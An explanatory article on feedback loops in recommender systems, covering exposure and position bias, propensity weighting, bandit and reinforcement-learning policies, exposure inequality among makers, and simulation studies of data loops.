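# Exposure Effects and Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems and AI Agents

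## How a recommender acts over many turns

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items for a user from a collection too large for anyone to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products or job adverts. Most people who go online encounter several recommenders a day, such as the feed of a social network, the home page of a music service or the list of similar shoes below the pair they are viewing. Large platforms run recommenders today. The early ones, in the 1990s, helped people cope with the many articles, songs and videos arriving through email lists, as Dean, Dong and colleagues recount in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024).

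A recommender repeatedly shows a user items, records the response, and uses that record to choose the next items. Researchers call showing an item "exposure", whether or not the user does anything with it. This cycle can create two kinds of feedback loop. In a data loop, the items shown produce the data that trains the next model, so the selection can drift even if no one's tastes change. In a preference loop, the items shown change what the user wants, and the system then learns from the user's changed behavior. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the fact that both loops can produce the same click data.

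### From the stock to the page

Scoring every item in the stock at every visit would take too long, so large platforms work in stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished page back to its sources. When a user opens the feed, the first stage gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters throw out posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A ranking model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining candidate: that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. A weighted sum turns them into one number:

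score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(repost) + …

Here P(like) is the estimated probability of a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives to likes. The top-scoring posts go onto the page, along with adverts and suggested accounts to follow.

X released a rewritten system in January 2026 that kept the same basic structure. According to the notes to the newer code (X, 2026), one model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A second model predicts the user's actions on those posts. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so posts that seem likely to provoke them rank lower. A single model can also handle both retrieval and ranking. *UniPinRec* (2026) describes how Pinterest trains the two on one shared network.

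Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as likes, clicks, replies and watch time, that a platform uses as a signal of interest, though an imperfect one. *MTRec* (2025) reports a trial on a short-video platform whose ranker had learned from clicks alone, and notes that a click does not mean the user liked the video. Its method raised average viewing time by about 7%, but viewing time is also an engagement measure, so the trial does not show whether people were more satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to measuring satisfaction, because the platform also trained on users' answers to questionnaires. Reported satisfaction and watch time both rose over a seven-day test, but a week is too short to show whether they would diverge later.

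The last stage is retraining. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a ranker that takes in up to 1,000 posts from a member's past feed, along with the member's response to each, and typically scores 512 candidates per request. LinkedIn updates its feed models daily on the newest interactions. A member's response therefore affects later rankings in two ways. It becomes part of that member's history, which the model uses as input on a later visit, and part of the training data, which changes the model for everyone.

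### Three turns on a video app

In this example, which uses invented figures, a woman is using a video app. The app has ten million videos and first narrows them to 500 for her. Its designers score each video by adding the probability that she watches it to the end to three times the probability that she shares it. A motorcycle stunt gets 0.60 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.63, a cooking clip 0.50 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.56, and a lesson in bicycle repair 0.30 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.45. The app plays one video at a time. It plays the stunt, and she watches all of it.

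She swipes to the next video. Her history now includes a stunt video she finished, so the model's estimate for another one rises, and a second stunt video plays. She stops watching halfway through. The third turn comes the next evening, after the app has retrained its model overnight on her log and everyone else's. Many other people finished stunt videos too. The app shows her a third one, and she watches it to the end.

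Her log now holds three stunt videos, two of which she finished. It holds nothing about bicycle repair because she was never shown any, and such gaps are one of several ways click records mislead. We also can't tell from the log whether she liked stunts from the start or came to like them over the two evenings. Coming to like them would be a preference shift, meaning a change in what she wants. That is different from a change in the system's record of her, which happened in either case.

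Dean and colleagues model such an exchange as two coupled systems, where the output of each is the input of the other. In their toy example of boredom, the user has an attention span *x*, the app plays a video of quality *y*, and watch time is *y* times *x*. The attention span then becomes 0.5*x* + *y*, so it halves and then rises by the quality of the video. If *x* starts at 1 and the first video has quality 1, attention rises to 1.5, and a second video of quality 1 earns 1.5 units of watch time. If the first video instead has quality 0.2, attention falls to 0.7, and the same second video earns only 0.7. Someone who judged the second video by watch time alone would rate it more than twice as high in the first case. Dean and colleagues object that standard retrieval models do something similar, since they treat the viewer's tastes as fixed while the system may be changing them.

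Researchers study four things about a sequence like this: which items ever reach people, what the recommender learns when it gets feedback only on the items it played, what the user comes to want, and who can check any of this. The woman can check only her own screen. X is unusually open for its industry, yet Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in its released code that all default to zero, because the company sets the working values elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore find out which kinds of engagement the model predicts, but not how much each one counts.

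### Looking one turn ahead, or many

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick what to show, given its record of the user. The simplest policy, which the video app used, predicts the user's next response to each item and shows the item that scores highest. Such a system is myopic because its horizon, the number of future turns it counts when scoring a choice, is one.

A bandit algorithm adds exploration, which means showing items of uncertain appeal in order to learn about them. (The name comes from the gambler who faces a row of slot machines and does not know which pays best.) Some bandits explore by chance, picking at random on a small share of occasions. Others add a bonus for uncertainty. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, use a method of the second type at the American retailer Target, where in outline

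score = predicted reward + α · uncertainty

The uncertainty is large for an option the system has seldom shown in similar circumstances, and it shrinks with each showing. The number α sets how much weight the designers give to gaining information. In the video app, a bonus of 0.30 would lift the repair lesson from 0.45 to 0.75, ahead of a stunt at 0.63 with a bonus of 0.05. The system would show her the lesson once, and the log would finally include her response to it.

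A bandit learns over many turns, but it does not plan ahead. It scores each choice by the immediate response, so it is myopic too.

Reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, a system built at Pinterest, state the goal in the usual form:

V(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

The state s₀ is the system's record at the start, here a numerical summary of the user's interests plus the latest items and the user's reaction to each. The reward rₜ is a number representing the user's response at turn t, and the designers choose the number assigned to a save or a hide. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and reduces later rewards more. T is the last turn counted. E is the average over all the ways the user might respond, so V is the expected total of discounted rewards for a given policy starting from s₀. The policy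 is trained to make V large.

Setting γ to 0 leaves only the first reward, which makes the system myopic again. Suppose the reward is 1 for each video the woman finishes. If the app opens with a stunt, her chances of finishing the three videos are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, because she tires of them. If it opens with the repair lesson, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The myopic system picks the stunt, 0.6 against 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.243 = 1.203 for the stunt and 0.3 + 0.54 + 0.567 = 1.407 for the lesson, so the system picks the lesson. With γ = 0.5, the stunt still wins, 0.875 to 0.775, so the choice depends on the value of γ, which users never see.

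The sum also doesn't depend on why the later chances are higher. She may have liked bicycles all along, or the lesson may have made her like them. The sum is 1.407 either way, which is why people worry that a long horizon gives a system an incentive to change its users.

### What large products use

It is well documented that some of the largest platforms rank content by predicting the user's next engagement. LinkedIn's ranker does this, and Hertel and colleagues report that it serves most of the feed traffic of a network with 1.2 billion members. In live comparisons with the previous model, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. X's published ranking code has the same basic design.

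Bandits tend to handle smaller decisions around the ranker. Spotify has used one since March 2025 to divide each user's Home page between music and podcasts (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*). It picks the mix at random 1.5% of the time. Feijer and colleagues found it better to draw from mixes near the user's past habits, since fully random pages strayed too far from what people liked. The reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the page and 0 otherwise, which they say captures short-term engagement.

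At Target, the bandit picks and orders seven of 18 possible rows of suggestions, and engineers retrain it daily. In a live test of almost two weeks, clicks rose by 4.9% on the website and 2.4% in the app. Rath and colleagues chose a bandit as a compromise because a ranker that learns from old records cannot try new orderings, and full reinforcement learning is complicated and needs a lot of data. According to *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025), production systems often use a cruder method for engineering reasons, showing random items some of the time, although theory favours more sophisticated ones.

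Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the deployment of reinforcement learning at web scale "remains scarce". They trained a policy against a simulated user, built from an existing next-response model, and then tested it on real people on a video platform. It increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that the production model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page is a reinforcement-learning model that estimates the long-term value of a ranking.

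"Long-term" can mean as little as one session. The Pinterest horizon ends when the user leaves the app, and YouTube builds its reward from what happens within a session. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has tested a longer horizon on live traffic. The method in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds up the clicks, views, follows and paid gifts between one viewer and one author across separate visits. Its output adjusts the ordinary ranker's score.

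All of this comes from companies writing about successful launches and trials. Their papers can show that a method is in use somewhere, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

### What "autonomous agent" can mean

In one sense, every system above is an autonomous agent. People choose the signals, the weights and the reward, and the policy then fills each page by itself and adapts as the data come in. Nobody at LinkedIn, for example, approves the order of a member's feed. Reinforcement learning textbooks use the word "agent" in this sense, which doesn't require a language model.

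The term can also mean a language model that runs or adjusts a recommender. At YouTube, Google's Gemini models propose changes to the ranker, write the code and start live experiments, while engineers supply the initial idea and review the metrics. Some of these changes rewrite the reward, so a language model has helped define what the ranker maximises. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes a general move in the industry from hand-tuned pipelines towards agents of this type. X's newer ranker, by contrast, uses the network design of the company's Grok language model but still predicts likes and replies.

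An assistant agent is a language-model system that searches, filters or acts for a user over several steps, and so decides what the user sees. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) define such an agent by a cycle in which it takes in the user's words and the results of its tools, reasons about the goal, may make a plan, acts, and updates its memory. Besides ranking items, it can ask the user a question, search the web, put something in a basket or reserve a room. They place recommenders on a scale of autonomy from L0, a passive ranker, to L6, a society of agents that so far exists only as an idea. They also distinguish agents that help an existing recommender from agents that do the recommending themselves.

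An assistant that makes recommendations over many turns has the same working parts as a feed. Someone who asks it for a quiet hotel in Lisbon may get three names after it has looked through forty. Those three are the exposure, the user's reply is the logged response, and the assistant's memory carries that reply into the next turn. The forty probably came from a booking site that had already ranked them, in which case two policies with different goals determine which of the available hotels the user sees.

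## Exposure, and why click records mislead

### What counts as exposure

Exposure differs from availability. The bicycle-repair lesson was available to the woman with the video app because it was among the 500 videos the app had picked out for her, but she had no exposure to it because the app never played it. If the app had listed the lesson eighth on a page of ten, she would have been exposed to it, but she might not have looked that far down, and then she would have paid it no attention. Reading the title would count as attention, and watching the lesson would count as consumption. Watching something is also different from wanting it, since people finish videos they wish they had skipped and would enjoy plenty of things that no system has ever shown them.

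Convention determines whether borderline cases count as exposure, such as a post that loads just below the bottom of a phone screen. Advertisers have a strict rule. According to *Media Rating Council Updates Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines*, a notice from the American advertisers' association ANA, a display advert on a desktop screen counts as viewable only if at least half its pixels are in view for one continuous second. A video advert needs two seconds. Researchers often use a looser definition. In *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury (2021) says that an item has an exposure of 2% if the system recommends it to two users out of 100, wherever it appears on their lists.

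Psychologists use the word "exposure" in the "mere exposure effect", people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. Exposure refers only to the encounter, not to any change in liking that follows.

### Why a missing click is ambiguous

A user who has not clicked on an item may dislike it or may never have seen it. In their survey of the field, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) use the term "exposure bias" for the error a system makes when it treats a missing click as a sign of dislike but the user was unaware of the item.

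Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DPR*, write the chance of an interaction as the chance that the user is interested multiplied by the chance of exposure. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, who work on search results, add that a user has to examine a result before clicking on it. Together these give

P(click) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(click, if noticed)

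Suppose an app shows one video to all its users and another to a fifth of them. In each case, 60% of the users shown the video notice it. Of those who notice, 10% click on the first video and 50% click on the second. Both videos get clicks from 6% of the app's users (1 × 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5), although the second appeals to five times as large a share of the people who notice it.

A log of everything the app showed would separate these two cases. But *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models that predict a user's next action learn only from clicks and purchases. It argues that without exposure logs, correlations in users' histories cannot reliably distinguish "not exposed" from "not of interest". Even a complete exposure log does not determine the middle term of the formula, because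 it records what was on the screen, not what the user noticed.

### Missing not at random

Ratings have the same problem. Statisticians call ratings "missing at random" if, given the ratings we have, the chance that one is missing does not depend on what it would have been. They call them "missing not at random" if it does, for instance because people rarely watch, and so rarely rate, films they expect to hate. If half of a film's audience would give it five stars and the other half one star, its true average is 3. But if 80% of the first group rate it and only 20% of the second do, the recorded average is 4.2, and collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not bring it down.

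Designers of early recommenders commonly assumed that ratings were missing at random, according to *PUID* (2026). Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. In 2006 they asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast, an online radio service, to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They compared the answers of 5,400 participants with the ratings the same people had already given to songs in the set that they had chosen to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

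Listeners who happened to rate the same song both times mostly rated it consistently, so it seems unlikely that people just rate more harshly in a survey. About 94% of participants said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. So the ratings missing from this record include many neutral ones as well as negative ones.

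The result mixes two causes, since LaunchCast users could steer their stations towards music they liked. Some songs went unrated because the listener chose not to rate them, and others because the station never played them. Marlin and colleagues also acknowledge that the difference between the two sets of ratings does not strictly disprove the assumption, which could still hold under a richer model of users' tastes. But I find it hard to reconcile the assumption with the survey answers.

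### Position bias

Position bias is people's tendency to click on items near the top of a list, whatever the items are. It is hard to measure from ordinary logs because a working recommender puts its best guesses at the top, and those items would attract more clicks anywhere. The solution is to show the same item at different positions in the list.

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, ran an experiment with 585 American adults who had used Reddit. They took ten-post snapshots of r/popular, the page Reddit shows to visitors who have not logged in. They rotated the posts in a circle, so that every post appeared at every rank while its neighbours stayed almost the same. Each participant saw three of these pages as still images, some with vote and comment counts and some without, and had two minutes per page to choose one to three posts to read more about.

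Participants chose the top post 628 times and the post at each of ranks six to ten between 386 and 456 times, about a third fewer on average. The odds of a choice, meaning the chance of a choice divided by the chance of no choice, fell slightly more, by about 40%. The decline was uneven, and participants chose the post at rank four (545 times) more often than those at ranks two (510) and three (506). Hiding the vote and comment counts made no clear difference.

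Moving a post from the lower half to the top therefore raised its odds of being chosen by roughly two-thirds. The odds rose by about 40% when the post's topic was one the participant had named as an interest. When asked how they had chosen, only 27 of the 585 participants mentioned position, while 550 mentioned content. They also did not rate posts placed higher as more relevant, trustworthy or well made, but they gave those ratings in a pop-up window that covered the rest of the page, which may have hidden an effect of position.

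The study measured choices, not eye movements, so we can't tell whether people overlooked the lower posts or saw them after using up their three picks. Either way, the top post gets some of its clicks because of its position, which is a problem for anyone interpreting click records. Ten posts in a still image are also a poor stand-in for a feed that scrolls endlessly.

*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to estimate how often users examine each position in search results relative to the first. The search engine swaps the first result with, say, the fifth on a random share of searches. If the results originally ranked first get 30 clicks per 100 searches when they stay there and 12 when they move to fifth place, users examine fifth place 12/30 = 0.4 times as often as first place, assuming that examination depends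 only on position. Swapping makes the search results worse while it lasts, so the paper proposes using old logs in which different ranking systems, assigned to searches at random, happened to put the same result in different places.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

A propensity is the chance that the system shows a given item to a given user. (In work on search results, including that of Joachims and colleagues, it usually means the chance that the user examines a result at a given rank.) If we know the propensities, we can correct the record by a method called inverse propensity weighting, which counts each click in inverse proportion to its chance of getting into the log:

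estimated clicks if everyone saw the item = Σ cᵤ / pᵤ

The sum runs over the users who saw the item. For each user u, cᵤ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and pᵤ is the propensity.

Say an app has 1,000 users. It shows item A to 900 of them, chosen at random, and gets 90 clicks. It shows item B to 100, also chosen at random, and gets 20. Raw clicks favour A by 90 to 20, and a model that trained on them would go on favouring it. But the propensity is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so the weighted totals are

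A: 90 / 0.9 = 100
B: 20 / 0.1 = 200

If everyone saw both items, we would expect B to get twice as many clicks as A. The method works because a person who would click on B has a one in ten chance of appearing in the log and counts as ten people when they do, so the two factors cancel on average.

Here the click rates alone, 10% for A and 20% for B, would have given the same answer. Weighting becomes necessary when the app chooses its audience. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users are cycling fans. The app shows a cycling video to 90 of the fans, of whom 45 click, and to 90 of the other 900 users, of whom 9 click. The click rate is 54 out of 180, or 30%, which suggests 300 clicks if everyone saw the video. Weighting gives 45 / 0.9 + 9 / 0.1 = 140 clicks. The estimate from the click rate is more than twice as high because the app favored the users most likely to click.

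The same idea lets engineers estimate how a new policy would perform before trying it on anyone. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) gives the usual form, which weights each click by the new policy's chance of showing the item divided by the old policy's chance. If the app showed each user either A or B, with a 90% chance of A, and received 90 clicks on A and 20 on B, the old policy earned 110 clicks. A policy that reversed the proportions would earn an estimated 90 × 0.1/0.9 + 20 × 0.9/0.1 = 190. This is a counterfactual estimate, meaning an estimate of what the same users would have done under a different policy.

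Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, liken a recommendation to a drug that only some patients receive, and borrow the weighting method from medical statistics. They tested it on a complete table of film ratings, so they could calculate the true errors. They hid about 95% of the table in a way that mimicked the skew of real rating data, then scored two deliberately faulty predictors. The first predicted five stars for some films that users had rated one star, and the second predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look far better. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026. The test favoured the method, because Schnabel and colleagues had set the propensities themselves and so knew them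 exactly.

### Where the correction fails

The estimate for B rests on 20 clicks that each count ten times. With 100 showings and a click rate of 20%, chance commonly moves the number of clicks by four in either direction, which moves the estimate by 40. For A, chance moves the number of clicks by about nine but the estimate by only ten. If an item had a propensity of one in a thousand, a single click on it would count as a thousand.

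Engineers can reduce the estimate's variance in several ways, which *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes as trade-offs between bias and variance. Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of five, B's total falls to 20 × 5 = 100, the same as A's, so in this case clipping removes the difference we were looking for. Self-normalising divides the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights of everyone who saw the item. If the app happened to show B to 120 people instead of 100 and got 24 clicks, the plain method would estimate 240 clicks, while the self-normalised one would give a rate of 240/1,200, or 20%, and so 200 clicks as before. Self-normalising generally adds a small bias. A "doubly robust" estimate combines the weights with a model's predictions of the missing responses.

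The propensities also have to be accurate. A platform that chooses items by a known random rule can record each item's propensity. Outsiders, and platforms that did not keep such records, have to estimate them. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers often calculate propensities from item popularity with a simple formula, and that setting them well is still a major challenge. Popularity is a questionable basis because it already reflects both appeal and past exposure. Huang and colleagues add that the chance of exposure changes over time, with new releases and promotions, while the standard method gives each interaction a fixed weight.

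Weighting can't correct for an item that the system never shows, because its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call such items blind spots and prove that the resulting error equals the reward the new policy would have earned from them. If a new policy would show 500 users an item that the old one never showed, and 150 of them would click, the estimate comes out 150 clicks too low, however long the log is.

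Blind spots are common, since a policy that always plays the highest-scoring video gives every other video a propensity of zero at that moment. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three partial remedies: barring the new policy from items the old one never showed, filling in those items' rewards with a model's predictions, or allowing only new policies that rarely choose such items. They found the last particularly effective, but it keeps the new policy close to what the system has already tried, so learning about the unseen items still takes exploration. Even with exploration, the weights can be large. If Spotify picks a mix of music and podcasts at random 1.5% of the time, a mix that comes up only in those random picks has a propensity of at most 0.015, and each stream from it gets a weight of at least 1/0.015, or about 67.

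### How exposure divides among makers

Exposure matters to the people who make the items as well as to those who see them. If a musician's songs never appear on a listener's page, the listener cannot play them from there, however good they are. Mansoury therefore measures exposure for each item and also for each supplier, adding up the exposure of all items from the same artist, seller or studio.

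A common measure of how unevenly it falls is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Line up n makers from the least shown to the most shown, and let xₖ be the share of all exposure that goes to the k-th maker in the line. In the version Mansoury uses,

G = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ (2k − n − 1) xₖ, summed over k = 1, 2, …, n

G is 0 when all makers have equal shares and 1 when one maker has everything. If four musicians have 5%, 10%, 15% and 70% of the exposure, the multipliers 2k − n − 1 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The sum is then −0.15 − 0.10 + 0.15 + 2.10 = 2.00, and G = 2.00 / 3 ≈ 0.67. Some textbooks divide by n instead of n − 1, which would give 0.50 for the same musicians, so figures from different sources are not always comparable.

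The answer also depends on whom we count. If the service carries six more musicians it never shows to anyone, including them raises G from 0.67 to 0.89. Counting songs can also give a different result from counting musicians. Suppose ten songs each get 10% of the exposure, but one musician made seven and three others made one each. The Gini coefficient is 0 for the songs and 0.6 for the musicians.

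Mansoury's count gives a musician who always appears eighth on the list as much exposure as one who always appears first. Some researchers therefore give higher positions more weight, and the Reddit experiment suggests that they are right to. But no version of the coefficient measures what listeners want. A high figure could mean that the system recommends good musicians too rarely, or that most listeners prefer the same one. To find out which, we would need to know how people respond to musicians they have not yet heard.

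## When the system trains on its own choices

A data loop can preserve a model's error even when nobody's tastes change. The error affects which items people see, and their responses to those items may never correct it.

### Two videos with the same appeal

Suppose an app has two videos, A and B, and each has a 10% chance of being clicked when shown. The app first shows each one 100 times. By luck, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8, so the app records click rates of 12% and 8%. From then on, it always shows the video with the higher recorded rate.

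A's record soon becomes more accurate. Another 1,000 showings should add roughly 100 clicks, bringing its total to 112 out of 1,100, or 10.2%. B's record stays at 8 out of 100 because the app has stopped showing it. Since A's true rate of 10% is higher than B's recorded 8%, the app could run for years without any sign that the two are equally good. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct this log, because B's chance of exposure is now zero.

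In about one case in eight, a long unlucky run would still pull A's record below 8%. The app would then switch to B, and B's record would climb towards 10% while A's stayed too low. A recorded rate that is too high comes down as the app keeps showing the video, but one that is too low stays where it is because the app stops showing the video.

If the app explores on 10% of showings by picking one of the two videos at random, B gets half of those, or 5% of all showings. Over the next 10,000 showings, B gets about 500 showings and 50 more clicks, so its record rises to 58 clicks in 600 showings, or 9.7%. A's record will be about 10.0%. With a gap this small, chance will soon put B ahead, and the lead will switch back and forth.

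The original error didn't harm users, because the videos were equally good, but it deprived B's maker of an audience. If B's true rate were 12% instead, an app without exploration would usually keep showing A and get a rate of 10%. With exploration, B's record should overtake A's after a little over 2,000 showings. The app's overall rate would then be about 11.9%, slightly below 12% because it would still show A 5% of the time.

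### The early simulations

Real catalogues have far more than two items, which makes the loop's effects hard to work out by hand. Researchers therefore used simulations, in which they could fix users' tastes and observe how the log changed.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. The choice depended on how much the user expected to like the item and on its place in the list, with second place counting 57% as much as first.

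The study tested four ordinary recommenders, based respectively on overall popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices, and patterns in everyone's choices (matrix factorisation). It also tested a random recommender and an ideal one with perfect information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

Chaney and colleagues were mainly concerned with homogenisation, meaning that users' consumption grows more alike. They measured it by taking two users and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If each has chosen ten items and four are the same, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so they counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

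When each recommender trained only once, the excess overlap soon faded. When the recommenders retrained after every round, it grew under all four ordinary ones, with no corresponding gain in users' enjoyment. Even users paired at random became more alike than they would have been under the ideal recommender.

Some users were harmed more than others, and those who enjoyed their items less had generally become more like their nearest match. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the models represent everyone with a small number of traits. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show that homogenisation caused the lower enjoyment. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data both reduced the overlap and raised enjoyment.

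Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, looked at popularity bias, the tendency to show already popular items more than their appeal to the user warrants. They begin with some arithmetic. Say the log holds N interactions with items of average popularity P. The recommended items are more popular than that by a margin d, and users accept K of them. Then

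new average popularity = P + K·d / (N + K)

If the log holds 1,000 interactions with an average popularity of 100, and users accept 200 recommendations averaging 150, the new average is 100 + 200 × 50 / 1,200 = 108.3. The next model trains on a log that leans further towards popular items. The formula assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the log's average, which depends on the recommender.

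They therefore tested three recommenders on MovieLens, a collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the ratings and gave everyone a list of films. Simulated users then added films from their lists to their records. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three, and the recommenders covered less of the catalogue.

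Women made up 28% of the users and supplied a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in their records moved towards that of the original population, which was mostly male. Men's records changed less. Mansoury and colleagues note that these are changes in the system's record of users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves. A woman whose record has filled up with films that men rated may therefore get worse recommendations.

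More recent work suggests that the effects of this loop depend heavily on the algorithm. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran a similar loop on four datasets covering films, music and shopping. Diversity fell and popularity bias grew under some algorithms but not all. They also tried re-ranking each list before users saw it, either to promote less popular items or to match the mix of popular and obscure items in the user's own history. With suitable settings, the benefits lasted through repeated retraining.

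### A loop with shoppers and listeners

In these simulations, every user takes what the recommender offers or at least reads its list. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) let users ignore the recommender some of the time. They were trying to resolve a conflict between earlier studies. Some studies found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but concentrate total consumption on fewer items. Others found that each person's consumption narrows too.

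Their simulation starts from two real records. One holds Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 items, and the other holds the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users across 9,254 artists. It then works like this:

1. A recommender trains on the early months of the real data.
2. On each simulated day, a user makes as many choices as the real person made on that date.
3. With a fixed probability called the adoption rate, the user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items. Items with higher scores are likelier picks.
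4. Otherwise the user chooses alone. The set to choose from is 40% items that are popular with everyone, 40% the user's own past favourites and 20% random items that are new to the user.
5. At the end of the month, the recommender retrains on the choices so far. The popular items and past favourites in step 4 are also brought up to date.

The loop runs for 24 months, which Barlacchi and colleagues call epochs. They tried adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% with eight recommenders.

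The measure of individual diversity is the Gini coefficient, applied this time to one person's purchases. A higher coefficient means less variety. Someone who buys coffee eight times and two other things once each has a coefficient of 0.47, while someone who buys the same three things four, three and three times has a coefficient of 0.07.

At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users with high adoption rates listened to much more varied music than those with low rates. On Amazon, the differences were mild. But at any fixed adoption rate, variety fell month after month in both datasets.

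Both findings can be true at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 for users who rarely follow recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 for users who usually do. The second group ends with more variety because its coefficient is lower, but both groups have narrowed by the same amount. The adoption rate mostly determines a group's starting level, and every group narrows over the following months.

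Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in diversity "illusory", and it is if the gap between the groups is read as an improvement over time. But the gap is the right measure of the recommender's effect on people, because it compares the same users at the same date under different degrees of reliance. Variety also fell when the adoption rate was zero, meaning nobody followed the recommender. That decline must come from the simulated users' own habits, and 80% of the items they consider when choosing alone are ones that they or everyone else already favour. The simulation is therefore little evidence that the recommender caused individual tastes to narrow.

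Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the extra variety came from Last.fm users spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to, and they found hardly any new ones.

The effects on the whole market were clearer, at least for shopping. With SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while electrical outlets lost 86% of their sales. The average overlap between shoppers more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm it rose by 15% at most, and under one recommender it fell slightly. Barlacchi and colleagues think the effects were weaker in the music data because listeners are spread over so many artists.

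### What the simulated users cannot do

All these results depend on rules that the researchers wrote for their users.

| Simulation | What users choose from | What decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Recommended items mixed with new ones | Fixed tastes and place in the list |
| Mansoury and colleagues | A recommended list | Place in the list |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | A list of 20, or a set of popular, familiar and random items | The recommender's score, or popularity and habit |
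| Holzleitner and colleagues | A list of 30 | Chance |

In the last three simulations, when users pick from the recommender's list, they ignore whether the item suits them. A real viewer who dislikes war films can swipe past one, and the system can learn from that. A simulated viewer may accept the film anyway, which logs false evidence of interest. These simulations therefore probably exaggerate how far the records drift.

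The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study have tastes of their own, so the homogenisation there is harder to dismiss. Those tastes are fixed, so changing preferences can't explain it. But the users must take exactly one item per round, and they can't get bored and leave. The simulations show that a data loop can narrow what people consume without changing what they want, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is on a real platform.

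### Exploration on a live platform

Exploration fixed the two-video app with almost no downside. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why its benefits are hard to measure on a real platform. An ordinary test changes the recommender for some users and compares them with the rest. Showing people unproven videos tends to lower their engagement slightly in the short run. But if exploration turns up a good video, the ordinary recommender starts showing it to the comparison group too. Both groups then benefit while only one has the loss in engagement, so comparing them understates the benefit of exploration.

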